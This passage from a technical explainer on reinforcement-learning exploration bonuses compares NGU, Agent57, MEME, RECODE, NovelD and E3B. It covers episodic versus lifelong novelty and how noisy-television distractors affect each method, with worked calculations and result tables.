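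They gave this embedding to NGU on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight 3D tasks in which the agent must use objects to reach an apple. NGU's average score rose from 3.3 to 9.8 on a task about navigating among cubes, and from 0 to 4.2 on one with a drawbridge, though results on the drawbridge task varied widely between runs. Its score stayed at zero on five of the eight tasks. RECODE solved some of those five even with the simpler embedding, so the embedding was not the only thing limiting NGU. *Agent57* (2020), which presents NGU's successor, lists better representations for exploration among the improvements that both agents need.

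## What does Agent57 add, and when does combining episodic and lifelong novelty help?

Agent57 computes its bonus exactly as NGU does, so any distractor that inflates NGU's bonus inflates Agent57's too. It differs from NGU in how it estimates future reward, how it chooses among its 32 policies, and how long a stretch of play it learns from at once.

Agent57 was designed to fix two faults in NGU. NGU collected the same amount of experience with every policy, whether or not the policy was useful in the game being played. Its learning could also become unstable when the bonus and the task reward differed greatly in size. In the Atari game Surround, NGU scored about as badly as random play, although R2D2, the algorithm it builds on, got the best possible score.

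### Separate values for task reward and bonus

Agents like NGU learn a value for each action, which is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes it. NGU has one network that estimates the task reward and the weighted bonus together. Agent57 uses two networks of identical design and adds their outputs:

value = task value + β × bonus value

Both networks train on the same recorded play, each with its own reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest combined value. *Agent57* proves that, with exact values, this leads to the same behaviour as a single estimate, because the value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their values. The practical advantage is that each network can adapt to the scale of one reward, whereas a single network has to output very different numbers for different β.

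The researchers tested this in an empty 15-by-15 room with one coin. Touching the coin gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. A policy with β = 0 should go straight to the coin. A policy with a large β should visit every other cell and avoid the coin, because touching it cuts off the bonus. By the earlier calculation for NGU's kernel, a new place earns a bonus of about 9.9, so with β = 0.3 each new cell would be worth about three times the coin's reward. As the researchers raised the largest β, NGU's β = 0 policy got worse at collecting the coin. With separate networks, it could still collect the coin over a much wider range of weights.

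Surround poses a similar choice. The player can trap the opponent, collect a reward and start again, or keep wandering and see new positions.

### A bandit scored on task return alone

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options and learns their payoffs by trying them. Agent57's options are 32 pairs of bonus weight β and discount factor γ. The weights still run from 0 to 0.3, but the discount factors now run from 0.99 to 0.9999. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its value with γ = 0.9999 and about 0.004% with γ = 0.99. As in NGU, the largest discount factors go with the smallest bonus weights.

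Each of the 256 parallel copies of the game has its own bandit, which works as follows:

1. In the first 32 episodes, it tries each pair once.
2. After that, at the start of each episode, it picks a pair at random with probability 0.5.
3. Otherwise, it picks the pair with the highest score, where score = average task return + √(1/N). Both the average and N, the number of times it has used the pair, cover only the last 160 episodes.
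4. The agent plays the whole episode with that pair. The bandit then records the total task reward, without discounting, and drops the oldest episode from its window.

The paper's text gives a window of 160 episodes, but its settings table lists 90. The window slides because the policies keep changing, which makes old results misleading. The term √(1/N) favours pairs with few recent trials. The bonus a policy collects does not affect its score.

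Suppose the 13 policies with the largest β all stand and watch a television, and no policy has yet found any task reward. Every average is then zero, so the score reduces to √(1/N), which is highest for whichever pair the bandit has used least. The bandit therefore cycles through the pairs. Each pair gets about 5 of the 160 episodes, and the 13 policies at the television get about 65 in total.

If one of the other policies starts to earn 100 points per episode, its score rises above 100, while the rest score at most 1. The bandit then picks that policy whenever it isn't choosing at random, so the policy gets about 83 of the 160 episodes. The policies at the television fall to roughly 33 episodes. They can't fall much further, because half of all choices remain random.

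The bandit can therefore move the agent away from a distractor only after some policy has found a task reward without the bandit's help. The same problem can return later. If two policies both collect 100 points, and then one watches television while the other searches for the next room, their scores stay equal until the search succeeds. The bandit protects the agent by choosing a different policy, and the bonus at the television remains as high as before.

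The reported scores come from a separate copy of the agent with its own bandit, which uses a window of 3,600 episodes and makes only 1% of its choices at random. The pairs it selected most often varied by game. In Hero, it mostly selected a large bonus weight throughout training. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it mostly selected exploratory policies at first, then shifted towards policies with a smaller bonus weight and a longer time horizon.

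### Results on 57 games

Agent57 was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark. NGU beat that score on 51. Agent57 beat it on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to beat it on the last game, Skiing.

The third change is a longer training window for the network's memory. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next, and it was trained on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80. The following average scores show where each change mattered.

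| Agent | Pitfall! | Montezuma's Revenge | Surround | Skiing | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 6,464 | 4,753 | 6.5 | −4,337 | 12,327 |
| R2D2 with bandit, no bonus | 0 | 3,000 | 10.0 | −3,851 | 67,306 |
| NGU with separate networks, no bandit | 15,195 | 11,540 | 9.8 | −19,818 | 44,771 |
| NGU with bandit, one network | 2,980 | 7,620 | −7.6 | −4,052 | 43,964 |
| Agent57 with 80-step windows | 16,403 | 7,967 | 9.6 | −4,279 | 17,254 |
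| Agent57 | 18,756 | 9,352 | 9.5 | −4,203 | 44,200 |

Separate networks solved Surround, where the bandit didn't help without them. The bandit solved Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, so the agent needs a discount close to 1. Longer windows made the biggest difference in Solaris. In Montezuma's Revenge, the full agent scored no higher than the version without a bandit. Scores in Pitfall! varied too much between runs to rank the better versions from the table.

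R2D2 with a bandit over discounts had no novelty bonus, yet it beat the human score on 54 of the 57 games, all except Pitfall!, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The bonus was therefore decisive for those three games. None of the 57 games contains a noisy TV added to trap the agent.

Some games have natural distractors, such as the reappearing banks in Bank Heist, which distracted the inverse-dynamics agent of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. Agent57 averaged about 23,100 on that game, far above the human score of 753. But R2D2 with a bandit averaged 27,100, so Agent57's high score doesn't show that its bonus resisted the distractor. The Atari results as a whole are weak evidence about how the bonus handles distractors.

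### MEME

DeepMind's later agent MEME reaches the human score on all 57 games with 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than Agent57. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) keeps NGU's bonus and improves the learning algorithm. MEME has 16 policies and trains all of them on every stretch of play, whichever policy produced it. It also limits how much each update can change the values. In tests on eight games, removing this limit and returning to Agent57's slower way of updating values reduced performance the most.

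With these changes, Agent57's separate value estimates were no longer important, as a version of MEME with a single combined estimate did about as well. The bandit's settings didn't seem to matter much either. Kapturowski and colleagues suspect that training every policy on all the data made the choice of policy less critical.

MEME also beat the human score on every game, after 505 million frames, when the games sometimes ignored the agent's action and repeated the previous one, but its average score fell slightly. The MEME paper attributes the drop to the embedding. The inverse dynamics model is trained on the actions the agent chose, so some of its labels are wrong when the game repeats the previous action instead.

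MEME also provides the closest thing to a test of whether the bandit protects against noise. Its bandit, like Agent57's, scores policies on task return, but MEME's performance still deteriorated in Saade and colleagues' noisy version of Montezuma's Revenge. The noise was in every frame, so it affected the bonus of every exploratory policy, and the bandit couldn't correct that by choosing among them.

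### When each kind of novelty works

An Atari game starts in much the same way in every episode. Many other environments generate a new map each time, so it is less clear what an agent should remember from earlier episodes. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) tests lifelong novelty, called global in the paper, separately from episodic novelty.

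The first experiments used exact counts in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks. In MultiRoom, the agent has to cross six rooms with walls of lava to reach a goal. The lifelong bonus is 1/√N, where N counts visits over all of training. The episodic bonus is 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 afterwards. A third bonus multiplies the two. All three can be based on counts of either the agent's position or the text message the game displays, such as "The door opens!".

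The table shows the average task reward over five runs, where the maximum possible is about 1. The last column measures how similar the maps look to the agent.

| Task | What the bonus counts | Number of maps | Lifelong | Episodic | Product | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | Positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | – | 1.00 |
| MultiRoom | Positions | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | – | 0.47 |
| MultiRoom | Positions | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | – | 0.36 |
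| MultiRoom | Positions | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | – | 0.28 |
| MultiRoom | Positions | Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Corridors | Positions | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| KeyRoom | Messages | Unlimited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom | Messages | Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

To measure similarity between maps, Henaff and colleagues calculate how much reward the agent could still get from each position or message on each map if it played perfectly. They then compare these values across maps using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the pattern is identical.

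The lifelong bonus fails when the pattern changes. Suppose the agent has thoroughly explored the top left corner on earlier maps, and the goal of the next map is there. The bonus for that corner is used up, so nothing draws the agent towards it. An episodic bonus resets on each map and encourages the agent to explore the whole map.

However, an episode may be too short for the agent to cover everything. For example, an environment might have ten corridors, only one of which leads to a reward, and episodes just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor gives the same episodic bonus, so an agent that settles on one has a one in ten chance of having picked the right one. A lifelong bonus for the first corridor gradually shrinks, so the agent tries the others. The episodic bonus gave very inconsistent results on the Corridors task, which resembles this example.

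In the table with unlimited maps, the lifelong bonus scores 0.00 on MultiRoom when it counts positions and 0.99 when it counts messages. The goal's position changes with every map, but a message about an opening door is a sign of progress on all of them. Whether lifelong novelty helps therefore depends on the features it counts as well as the environment, much as the effect of a television on a pseudo-count depends on the density model.

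Both bonuses can also fail because of the features they use. In KeyRoom, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, neither bonus solved the task when it counted positions. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a related problem for agents that see only part of their surroundings. Bonuses like E3B and NovelD measure the novelty of the current observation, but what matters to such an agent depends on what it saw earlier.

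Tests with images gave the same pattern. In Habitat, a realistic simulator of house interiors, each episode can take place in a different house. E3B, which extends episodic counts to embeddings, explored well, while the lifelong bonuses RND and ICM did poorly. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is the same game every time, RND did well and E3B poorly. The product of E3B and RND nearly matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge, and in Habitat it did better than RND but not as well as E3B alone. Multiplying the two bonuses is therefore safer when nobody knows how much the episodes have in common, but it is not always best.

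### Why multiply?

On 16 MiniHack tasks, Henaff and colleagues compared adding and multiplying episodic and lifelong bonuses that need no hand-picked features. Adding a lifelong bonus to E3B, which is episodic, made no meaningful difference, but multiplying E3B by RND or by the lifelong part of NovelD clearly improved the typical score.

Their explanation is that lifelong novelty shrinks during training and episodic novelty doesn't. Suppose the agent has visited one place 2,500 times and another 10,000 times, but neither in this episode. The lifelong bonuses are 0.02 and 0.01, and the episodic bonus is 1 for both. Adding the two bonuses gives almost the same total for each place, 1.02 and 1.01. Multiplying them gives 0.02 and 0.01, so the less-visited place still gets twice the bonus.

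Multiplying the two bonuses can also reduce the reward from a distractor, because the product is high only when both bonuses are high, while a sum stays high if either one does. If an agent views all 30 pictures on a television once per episode, an exact episodic count gives a total bonus of 30 in every episode. After 10,000 episodes the lifelong factor has fallen to 0.01, so the product is only 0.3. NGU's multiplier never falls below 1, so an NGU-style combination would still give 30. If the television instead shows endless noise that both counts treat as new, both factors stay at 1 and the product gives no protection.

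Henaff and colleagues found that combining NGU's episodic bonus with NovelD's lifelong bonus worked considerably worse than the combinations with E3B, though better than no bonus. They suggest the cause is how NGU measures distance. If one number in the embedding varies much more than the others, it dominates the distance, even when it is irrelevant to useful exploration. E3B rescales features according to how much they vary, which may make it less sensitive to irrelevant ones.

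Multiplying bonuses did less well in a later comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of up to four bonuses, made by adding them, multiplying them, taking the largest, or cycling through them one step at a time. The bonuses were ICM, NGU, E3B and RE3, which measures distances in a fixed random embedding. The tests covered eight MiniGrid tasks and eight from Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels. A cycling combination came first in 12 of the 16 tasks, and a product in two.

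Products did particularly badly in MiniGrid tasks with long chains of rooms and keys. Yuan and colleagues point out that a single factor near zero brings the whole product near zero. However, many of their products don't combine lifelong with episodic novelty in the way Henaff and colleagues did. For example, one product multiplies NGU by E3B. Both bonuses measure novelty within the current episode, and NGU already contains a lifelong factor.

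One result does fit the argument about distractors. In a MiniGrid task with moving obstacles, multiplying the bonuses worked better than adding them or taking their maximum. When one bonus reacts to something irrelevant, taking the maximum rewards the agent in full and adding rewards it in part. Cycling between bonuses also rewards the agent for the distraction whenever that bonus is active, yet it was the most robust method overall. The benchmarks contain no noisy television, so they don't show how well cycling would work with one.

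### RECODE uses one count for both

Either part of a combined bonus can fail when used alone, as Saade and colleagues found in Atari games. An episodic memory by itself couldn't solve Montezuma's Revenge, which requires memory across episodes. RND by itself couldn't solve Pitfall!, where much of the picture changes regardless of what the agent does.

RECODE, their own method, replaces both parts with a single memory of clusters that lasts throughout training. For each observation it computes

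bonus = 1/(√N + 0.01), where N = Σ (1 + c) × K

The sum runs over the clusters within a typical distance of the current embedding. Each cluster contributes (c + 1)K, where c is its visit count and K is a similarity of the kind NGU uses. The method then divides the bonus by a running measure of its spread.

On Atari, the memory holds 50,000 clusters, shared by all copies of the game. The counts shrink by 0.1% with every new observation, so old counts fade for places that the embedding now represents differently. Without this decay, scores dropped markedly in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. A cluster that the agent no longer visits still counts as one visit until a new cluster replaces it. In Montezuma's Revenge, clusters were typically about two million steps old, or hundreds of episodes.

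RECODE solved both games with this one bonus and was the first agent to reach the Pitfall! end screen. It beat the human score on six of the eight 3D tasks in DM-HARD-8.

Clustering alone can't explain why RECODE worked on the noisy version of Montezuma's Revenge. RECODE rarely gives a single odd frame its own cluster, but it calculates the frame's bonus before that step. If no cluster is within range, N is zero and the bonus is 100 before rescaling, compared with about 1 for a frame that exactly matches a cluster with a count near zero. Noise that reached the embedding could therefore still receive a very large bonus, at least until the typical distance had grown enough to put the noisy frames within range of a cluster.

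The embedding therefore has to remove the noise first. It seems to have done so in a version of the Random Disco Maze too. RECODE found the goal after 50 to 60 million steps, and its clusters spread evenly over the maze despite the flickering walls. But as in NGU's own test, the noise didn't depend on the agent's actions.

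## What happens to an episodic count when every observation contains a clock?

RECODE and NGU rely on an embedding to remove noise. Other methods count how often the agent has seen exactly the same observation in the current episode. These methods did well in small grid worlds with a new map for every episode. But if the observation includes a clock, no observation occurs twice, so every count is 1.

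### Three bonuses that contain a count

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined three such methods in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*. In the formulas below, the agent moves from observation s to observation s′, and N is the number of times it has seen s′ in this episode, including this time.

RIDE (Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration) rewards the agent for changing its surroundings, which it measures on an embedding φ:

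bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ × 1/√N

NovelD (Novelty Difference) rewards the agent for crossing from a familiar place into a less familiar one. It compares the RND errors of the two observations:

bonus = max(RND(s′) − α × RND(s), 0) if N = 1, and otherwise 0

AGAC (Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic) trains a second policy to imitate the agent, and rewards the agent for acting differently from its imitator:

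bonus = D(agent's policy, imitator's policy) + β/√N

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities.

The count looks like a minor part of all three methods. Henaff and colleagues note in their 2023 study that the original RIDE and NovelD papers justify it only as a way to stop the agent from going back and forth. To see how much this matters, suppose two neighbouring cells have RND errors of 0.8 and 1.0, and α is 0.1, the value in the MiniHack tests described below. Without the count, NovelD gives a bonus of 1.0 − 0.08 = 0.92 for stepping one way and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 for stepping back, so the agent can collect 1.62 per round trip until RND has learned both cells. With the count, each cell gives a bonus at most once per episode.

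When Henaff and colleagues removed the count from each of the three methods, all three failed to learn a MiniGrid task that earlier papers had used. On other MiniGrid tasks, removing the count either prevented learning or slowed it greatly. But the count isn't sufficient by itself. When Jiang and colleagues used only NovelD's first-visit rule as a bonus, it did fairly well on some MiniGrid tasks but remained far behind the full method.

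A clock has the same effect as removing the count, because N is always 1. RIDE then rewards only the change in the embedding, NovelD rewards only the difference in RND error, and AGAC adds the same constant β at every step.

### The time counter in MiniHack

MiniHack's dungeon tasks use the engine of NetHack, a game that represents its map with text symbols. Each observation contains the map, a list of numbers such as the agent's position and health, and a text message about what just happened. The numbers also include a time counter.

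Henaff and colleagues chose 16 tasks with sparse rewards. Nine involve navigating rooms, mazes and lava, and seven involve using objects such as wands and potions. They trained each agent for 50 million steps, with five runs per task.

Standard NovelD counts whole observations, including the counter, and it failed on 14 of the 16 tasks. A few observations do repeat because the counter occasionally pauses, for example when the agent walks into a wall. The researchers expect similar trouble outside games, since a household robot's camera may show a clock, a television or trees moving outside a window, any of which can make every image unique.

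An obvious repair is to count only part of the observation. The researchers tried three versions of this:

| What NovelD counts | Navigation tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's position | Excellent | Fails on all seven |
| The text message | Fails on most | Very good |
| The map of symbols | Good on some | Poor |

The position count solves MultiRoom but fails on Freeze, where the agent has to find and use a magical object. In one version of Freeze, the agent walks to a wand, picks it up, chooses the "zap" action and selects the wand. Most of these steps leave its position unchanged, so they don't earn a bonus. But each step produces a new message, so counting messages works well. It works less well in a row of rooms with open doors, where the only message the agent receives is that it has walked into a wall.

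Small changes to a task can determine whether a count works. The map count succeeded on a six-room MultiRoom task with open doors but failed on the same task with closed doors. Opening a door changes its symbol on the map, so every position the agent has already visited counts as new again, and the agent is rewarded for going back. Closed doors help the message count, because opening one produces a message.

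These repairs need someone who knows the task to decide what the agent should ignore. No single choice worked for both groups of tasks. The repair also didn't work for RIDE, which never received a positive reward in preliminary tests on two tasks, whether it counted positions or messages. Hou and colleagues similarly object that NovelD and several other methods need strong prior assumptions about the states.

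### E3B replaces the count with an ellipse

E3B (Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses), Henaff and colleagues' own method, doesn't require anyone to decide which observations are the same. It turns each observation s into an embedding φ(s), a vector of n numbers, and summarises the episode so far in a matrix C:

C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

bonus = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

The sum covers all earlier observations in the episode. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant, usually 0.1, that makes C invertible from the start. The embedding comes from an inverse dynamics model, as in NGU.

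C records how far the earlier embeddings extend in each direction, and one can picture it as an ellipse drawn around them. Written along the axes of that ellipse, the bonus is

bonus = Σ zᵢ²/cᵢ

where zᵢ is the length of the new embedding along axis i, and cᵢ is λ plus the sum of the squared lengths of all earlier embeddings along that axis. The agent earns a lot for an embedding that points in a direction with little earlier data, and little for one that points where many others did.

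The formula contains ordinary counting as a special case. Suppose an environment has few states and the embedding gives each its own coordinate, which is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise (a "one-hot" vector). Each visit then adds 1 to a single entry on the diagonal of C. After N earlier visits to the current state that entry is N + λ, so

bonus = 1/(N + λ)

which is practically 1/N. With λ = 0.1, the first visit pays 10, the second 0.91 and the third 0.48. This steep drop resembles NovelD's rule of paying only once. It may be an advantage within an episode, since the 2023 study found that paying only for the first visit worked better than an episodic bonus of 1/√N.

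Because inverting a large matrix at every step would be slow, E3B updates C⁻¹ directly with a standard formula for adding one vector. This made it about three times faster.

### What a clock and a noisy screen earn

E3B's formula gives some protection from a clock even if the embedding doesn't remove it. Suppose the embedding copies the clock into one coordinate, with value t at step t. That coordinate's entry in C is then about 1² + 2² + … + (t − 1)², or roughly t³/3, and the clock earns

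t²/(t³/3) = 3/t

After 100 steps, a new clock reading earns a bonus of 0.03. The bonus is this small because the clock uses only one direction in feature space. A neural network could encode different readings in many directions, which would make them look new for longer.

Random noise can fill many directions. Suppose each noisy frame gives a random embedding of length 1, spread evenly over all n dimensions. After t frames, each direction has received a share of about t/n, so C is roughly (t/n + λ)I. Once t is much larger than n, the bonus is therefore about

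bonus ≈ n/t

Earlier in the episode this approximation is wrong, because a few random vectors in a large space are nearly at right angles to one another, so each new one still looks new. A better estimate, b, covers both phases when n is large:

λb + (t/n) × b/(1 + b) = 1

This follows from the fact that the diagonal of C times its inverse sums to n. The λI part of C contributes λ × n × b to that sum. Each of the t stored frames contributes b/(1 + b), because storing a frame lowers its own bonus from b to that value.

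The table gives the resulting bonus, calculated rather than measured, for λ = 0.1 and embeddings of 256 and 1,024 dimensions, the typical range in Henaff and colleagues' experiments. The last column treats every frame as a separate state with its own coordinate.

| Noisy frames already seen this episode | 256 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions | Exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 128 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
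| 500 | 0.88 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.11 | 10 |

So E3B's bonus for endless noise does shrink, but in a 500-step episode with 1,024 dimensions it never falls much below 60% of its initial value. The bonus returns to 10 at the start of the next episode, because E3B resets C.

Elliptical bonuses come from research on bandits, and a well-known result there, the elliptical potential lemma, makes the argument more general. In a linear bandit, a vector describes each option, and the learner has to estimate an unknown linear function that gives the option's average payoff. The expression φᵀC⁻¹φ measures how uncertain the learner still is about an option. The lemma limits how much uncertainty the learner can meet in T choices. For vectors of length at most 1,

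Σ log(1 + bonus) ≤ n × log(1 + T/(nλ))

The limit holds because each new vector multiplies the determinant of C by 1 + bonus, and the determinant is largest when the vectors are spread equally across all n directions. This argument doesn't require the vectors to be random, so the limit also applies to a television that always shows the picture with the largest bonus, as long as the embedding stays fixed during the episode.

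This gives a limit on the total bonus. With λ = 0.1, the bonus per step never exceeds 10, so it is at most 4.2 times log(1 + bonus). An agent can therefore earn at most about 6,400 over 10,000 steps in 256 dimensions, compared with 100,000 from an exact count. For 500 steps in 1,024 dimensions, though, the lemma's limit is about 7,600. The agent can't earn more than 5,000 in that many steps even without the lemma, so the lemma guarantees nothing useful in an episode this short.

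As the bonus falls, real discoveries must also still earn more than familiar places. If noise fills every direction, a new room's embedding points in directions that are already full, so the room also earns about n/t. E3B works much better when noise and location use different directions. Suppose noise fills 100 directions, each place has its own direction, and noise and place each account for half of the embedding's squared length. After 50 steps on one spot, the agent would earn about 3 for staying and 8 for reaching a new place. After 1,000 steps, it would earn about 0.11 for staying and 5.1 for the new place. NGU's nearest-neighbour bonus hardly adapts in this way.

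Even then, the agent may be slow to learn that the television has lost its value. It sees the screen but not C, so similar-looking frames give a bonus of 10 at one moment and 0.1 at another. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that any bonus that depends on hidden counts has this problem, and that standard learning algorithms assume rewards follow fixed rules. They added C to the policy's inputs, which improved E3B's exploration on generated maps.

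### How well E3B works

On the 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B received the full observation, including the time counter. It clearly outperformed every other method, including RND, ICM, RIDE and all the versions of NovelD, by mean, median and interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results). It did well on both navigation and object tasks without anyone specifying which part of the observation to use.

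The second test used VizDoom, a 3D shooting game in which the agent sees only images. The map was the same in every episode. One version of the task had frequent rewards, and two had sparse rewards. An agent without a bonus solved only the version with frequent rewards. E3B solved both sparse versions, but so did RIDE and ICM, so this test doesn't show that E3B has an advantage over the older bonuses.

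E3B had a clear advantage in Habitat, a simulator of house interiors. The researchers used scans of 1,000 buildings, 800 of them for training, and trained agents for 225 million steps, each using only its exploration bonus. They then tested the agents in unseen buildings and measured how much of the floor area came into view. E3B revealed significantly more than ICM, RND, NovelD and two agents that acted at random.

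NovelD probably had the unique-observation problem in Habitat too, because its count combined a heavily reduced version of the image with the agent's coordinates and compass heading. An agent that moves 25 centimetres at a time and turns by 10 degrees will seldom return to exactly the same coordinates, even when it is back in the same room. The test therefore supports the elliptical bonus over exact counting, but it didn't include a television.

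### What the embedding contributes

Henaff and colleagues repeated the MiniHack tests with two other embeddings, a network with fixed random weights and the agent's policy network, to find out how much the embedding matters. Both did significantly worse than the inverse dynamics embedding, as did a version that never reset C between episodes. The value of λ mattered much less, with no significant difference between 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

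The poor result with random weights suggests that the ellipse doesn't handle MiniHack's irrelevant details by itself, although the calculation above implies that a clock in a single coordinate should do little harm. A random network mixes irrelevant changes with everything else, as in the Random Disco Maze. It also devotes as much of its output to irrelevant features as to relevant ones, so an agent can earn a bonus by varying either.

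An inverse dynamics model has no obvious use for a clock, but a clock could still enter the embedding in two ways. In MiniHack specifically, the counter pauses when the agent walks into a wall or searches its inventory, so whether the counter has moved reveals something about the action. More generally, if the agent usually walks in the first half of an episode and uses objects in the second, the time alone helps predict what it did. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) finds a related weakness in inverse models, which remain vulnerable, even when they span several steps, to distractors that vary together with what the agent controls. E3B's results suggest that neither effect was serious in MiniHack, though nobody measured how much of the clock its embedding retained.

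### Later failures

E3B can also hurt performance when there is no distractor. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tests it on a task where the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error. Each wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it must remember the steps that worked. When the only reward came at the end of the path, E3B raised the success rate of an agent with one type of memory network, RetNet, from 16% to 56%. When the task also rewarded each step forward along the path, the same agent succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus and 61% with E3B.

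The likely reason is that E3B gives a bonus at every step, which interferes with a task reward that already guides the agent correctly. NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits and interfered less, with a success rate of 78%. On the single-reward version, E3B lowered the success rate of an agent with no memory from 6% to almost zero. The agent reached more of the map but couldn't remember what it had found.

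Other failures do involve distractors. MiniHack's object tasks normally offer 78 actions, most of them useless for the task. With all 78 available, no method, including E3B, solved these tasks. The E3B agent kept trying irrelevant actions, such as paying an absent shopkeeper or attacking empty space, because each produced a new message. Henaff and colleagues suspect that the embedding kept the messages because they reveal which action the agent took. They therefore restricted the agents to useful actions in the seven object tasks. E3B's good results on those tasks thus also depended on a person knowing what the agent could ignore, although that person edited the list of actions instead of the observation.

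Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested E3B with a noisy television that the agent could operate. In three MiniGrid tasks, the otherwise useless "drop" action randomly changed the colours of the floor or of an orb added to the picture. E3B's successes fell to almost zero on all three, as did those of RND and ICM. The two methods that still succeeded reward disagreement among five models' predictions of what comes next. For pure noise, this disagreement disappears once all the models have learned the noise's average.

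This setting was hard for E3B, however, because the agents learned from imagined sequences of only 15 steps inside a learned model of the environment, so the ellipse had almost no time to fill. By the formula above, the bonus for noise in 256 dimensions would still be about 95% of its initial value after 15 frames. E3B also ranked last across all 12 tasks in the study, seven of which had no added noise. Joseph and colleagues attribute its low rank to the short sequences.

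## What if the noise responds to the agent's own actions?

NGU's embedding, which is trained with an inverse model, can ignore the flickering walls of the Random Disco Maze because they don't help predict the agent's action. A television with a remote control is a harder case, because a change of picture is the best evidence that the agent pressed the button. Episodic Curiosity has no inverse model, but it still did worst, relative to an agent that knew its true position, when a button controlled endless noise.

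### Why the filter lets some of the picture through

Suppose an agent faces a screen and has two actions. "Wait" leaves the picture as it is, and "switch" replaces it with a random new one. The inverse dynamics model has to infer the action from the embeddings of the frames before and after it. If the embedding contains no information about the picture, the two vectors are identical after either action and the model can only guess. The model can do better than guessing only if the embedding differs between at least some pictures.

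Anything the embedding keeps affects the bonus. A new picture can produce a vector unlike any in NGU's memory, or one that points outside E3B's ellipse, and the agent then collects a bonus as if it had reached a new place. Joseph and colleagues point out that the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. Training on actions makes the embedding keep information about when the picture changes, and the embedding can also keep the unpredictable content.

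The argument proves that the embedding keeps something. It doesn't prove that the embedding keeps enough to trap the agent.

### How many pictures must the embedding tell apart?

Suppose the embedding sorts all possible pictures evenly into m groups and gives every picture in a group the same vector, or code. After a switch, the new picture falls into the old picture's group with probability 1/m, and the model misses the change. It detects the change with probability

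1 − 1/m

so ten codes are enough to detect 90% of switches, even if the television never repeats a picture. An embedding could get there by copying very little. A single pixel with 8 grey levels reveals 87.5% of switches, and two such pixels reveal 98.4%.

The table extends this calculation. The third column gives the average uncertainty that remains about the action if the agent waits and switches equally often, where 1 bit is a pure guess. When two codes match, the probability that the agent switched is then 1/(m + 1). The last column gives the count-based bonus 1/√N after 1,000 switches on one spot, when each code has occurred about 1,000/m times.

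| Codes | Switches detected | Uncertainty left | Bonus after 1,000 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 bit | 0.03 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.69 bits | 0.04 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.24 bits | 0.10 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.04 bits | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.006 bits | 1.0 |

If the pictures are grouped into ten codes, a television with endless pictures is equivalent to one with ten, and the agent soon stops earning a count-based bonus from it, but with a thousand codes the bonus is still at its maximum after a thousand switches.

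Training favours more codes, but the benefit of each extra code shrinks. Going from one code to ten removes 0.76 bits of uncertainty, while going from 100 to 1,000 removes about 0.03. But the training of ICM, NGU and E3B doesn't penalise extra codes. A network that copies the whole screen predicts the action slightly better than one that copies two pixels. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two a real network comes to resemble.

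Even ten codes can slow exploration. If the picture stays on the screen while the agent walks, every place has ten versions. An agent could walk down a corridor of 20 cells, switch the channel and walk back through 20 states that its memory has never recorded. Over all ten channels, a bonus of 1 for each first visit could add up to 200 for this corridor instead of 20. When states in MiniHack were counted by their map, opening a door likewise made visited places count as new. The agent would eventually run out of new versions, but an episode might end first.

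Sometimes the embedding doesn't need to keep any of the picture. If all the other actions move the agent, the model can recognise a switch by the lack of movement. If the action replaces the entire view with a photograph, the embedding needs only one code for "photograph", however many photographs there are. Tests of action-triggered noise therefore differ in how much of the noise the embedding must keep.

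### What multi-step inverse models guarantee

One-step inverse models can also discard too much, so that they may give the same code to different places. NGU's kind of embedding fails this way in the ring of six states. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* found the same fault with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions. A one-step model merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions, although they are far apart. An autoencoder instead merged positions that looked alike.

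The paper's own method, AC-State, changes the training in two ways. First, the model predicts the first action from the current observation and the one k steps later, with k drawn at random up to some maximum. This separates places that a one-step model merges, because the first move towards each is different. Second, AC-State uses a bottleneck to search for the embedding with the fewest codes among those that predict the action equally well. Without the bottleneck, an embedding that copied the whole image, including the noise, would be an equally good solution.

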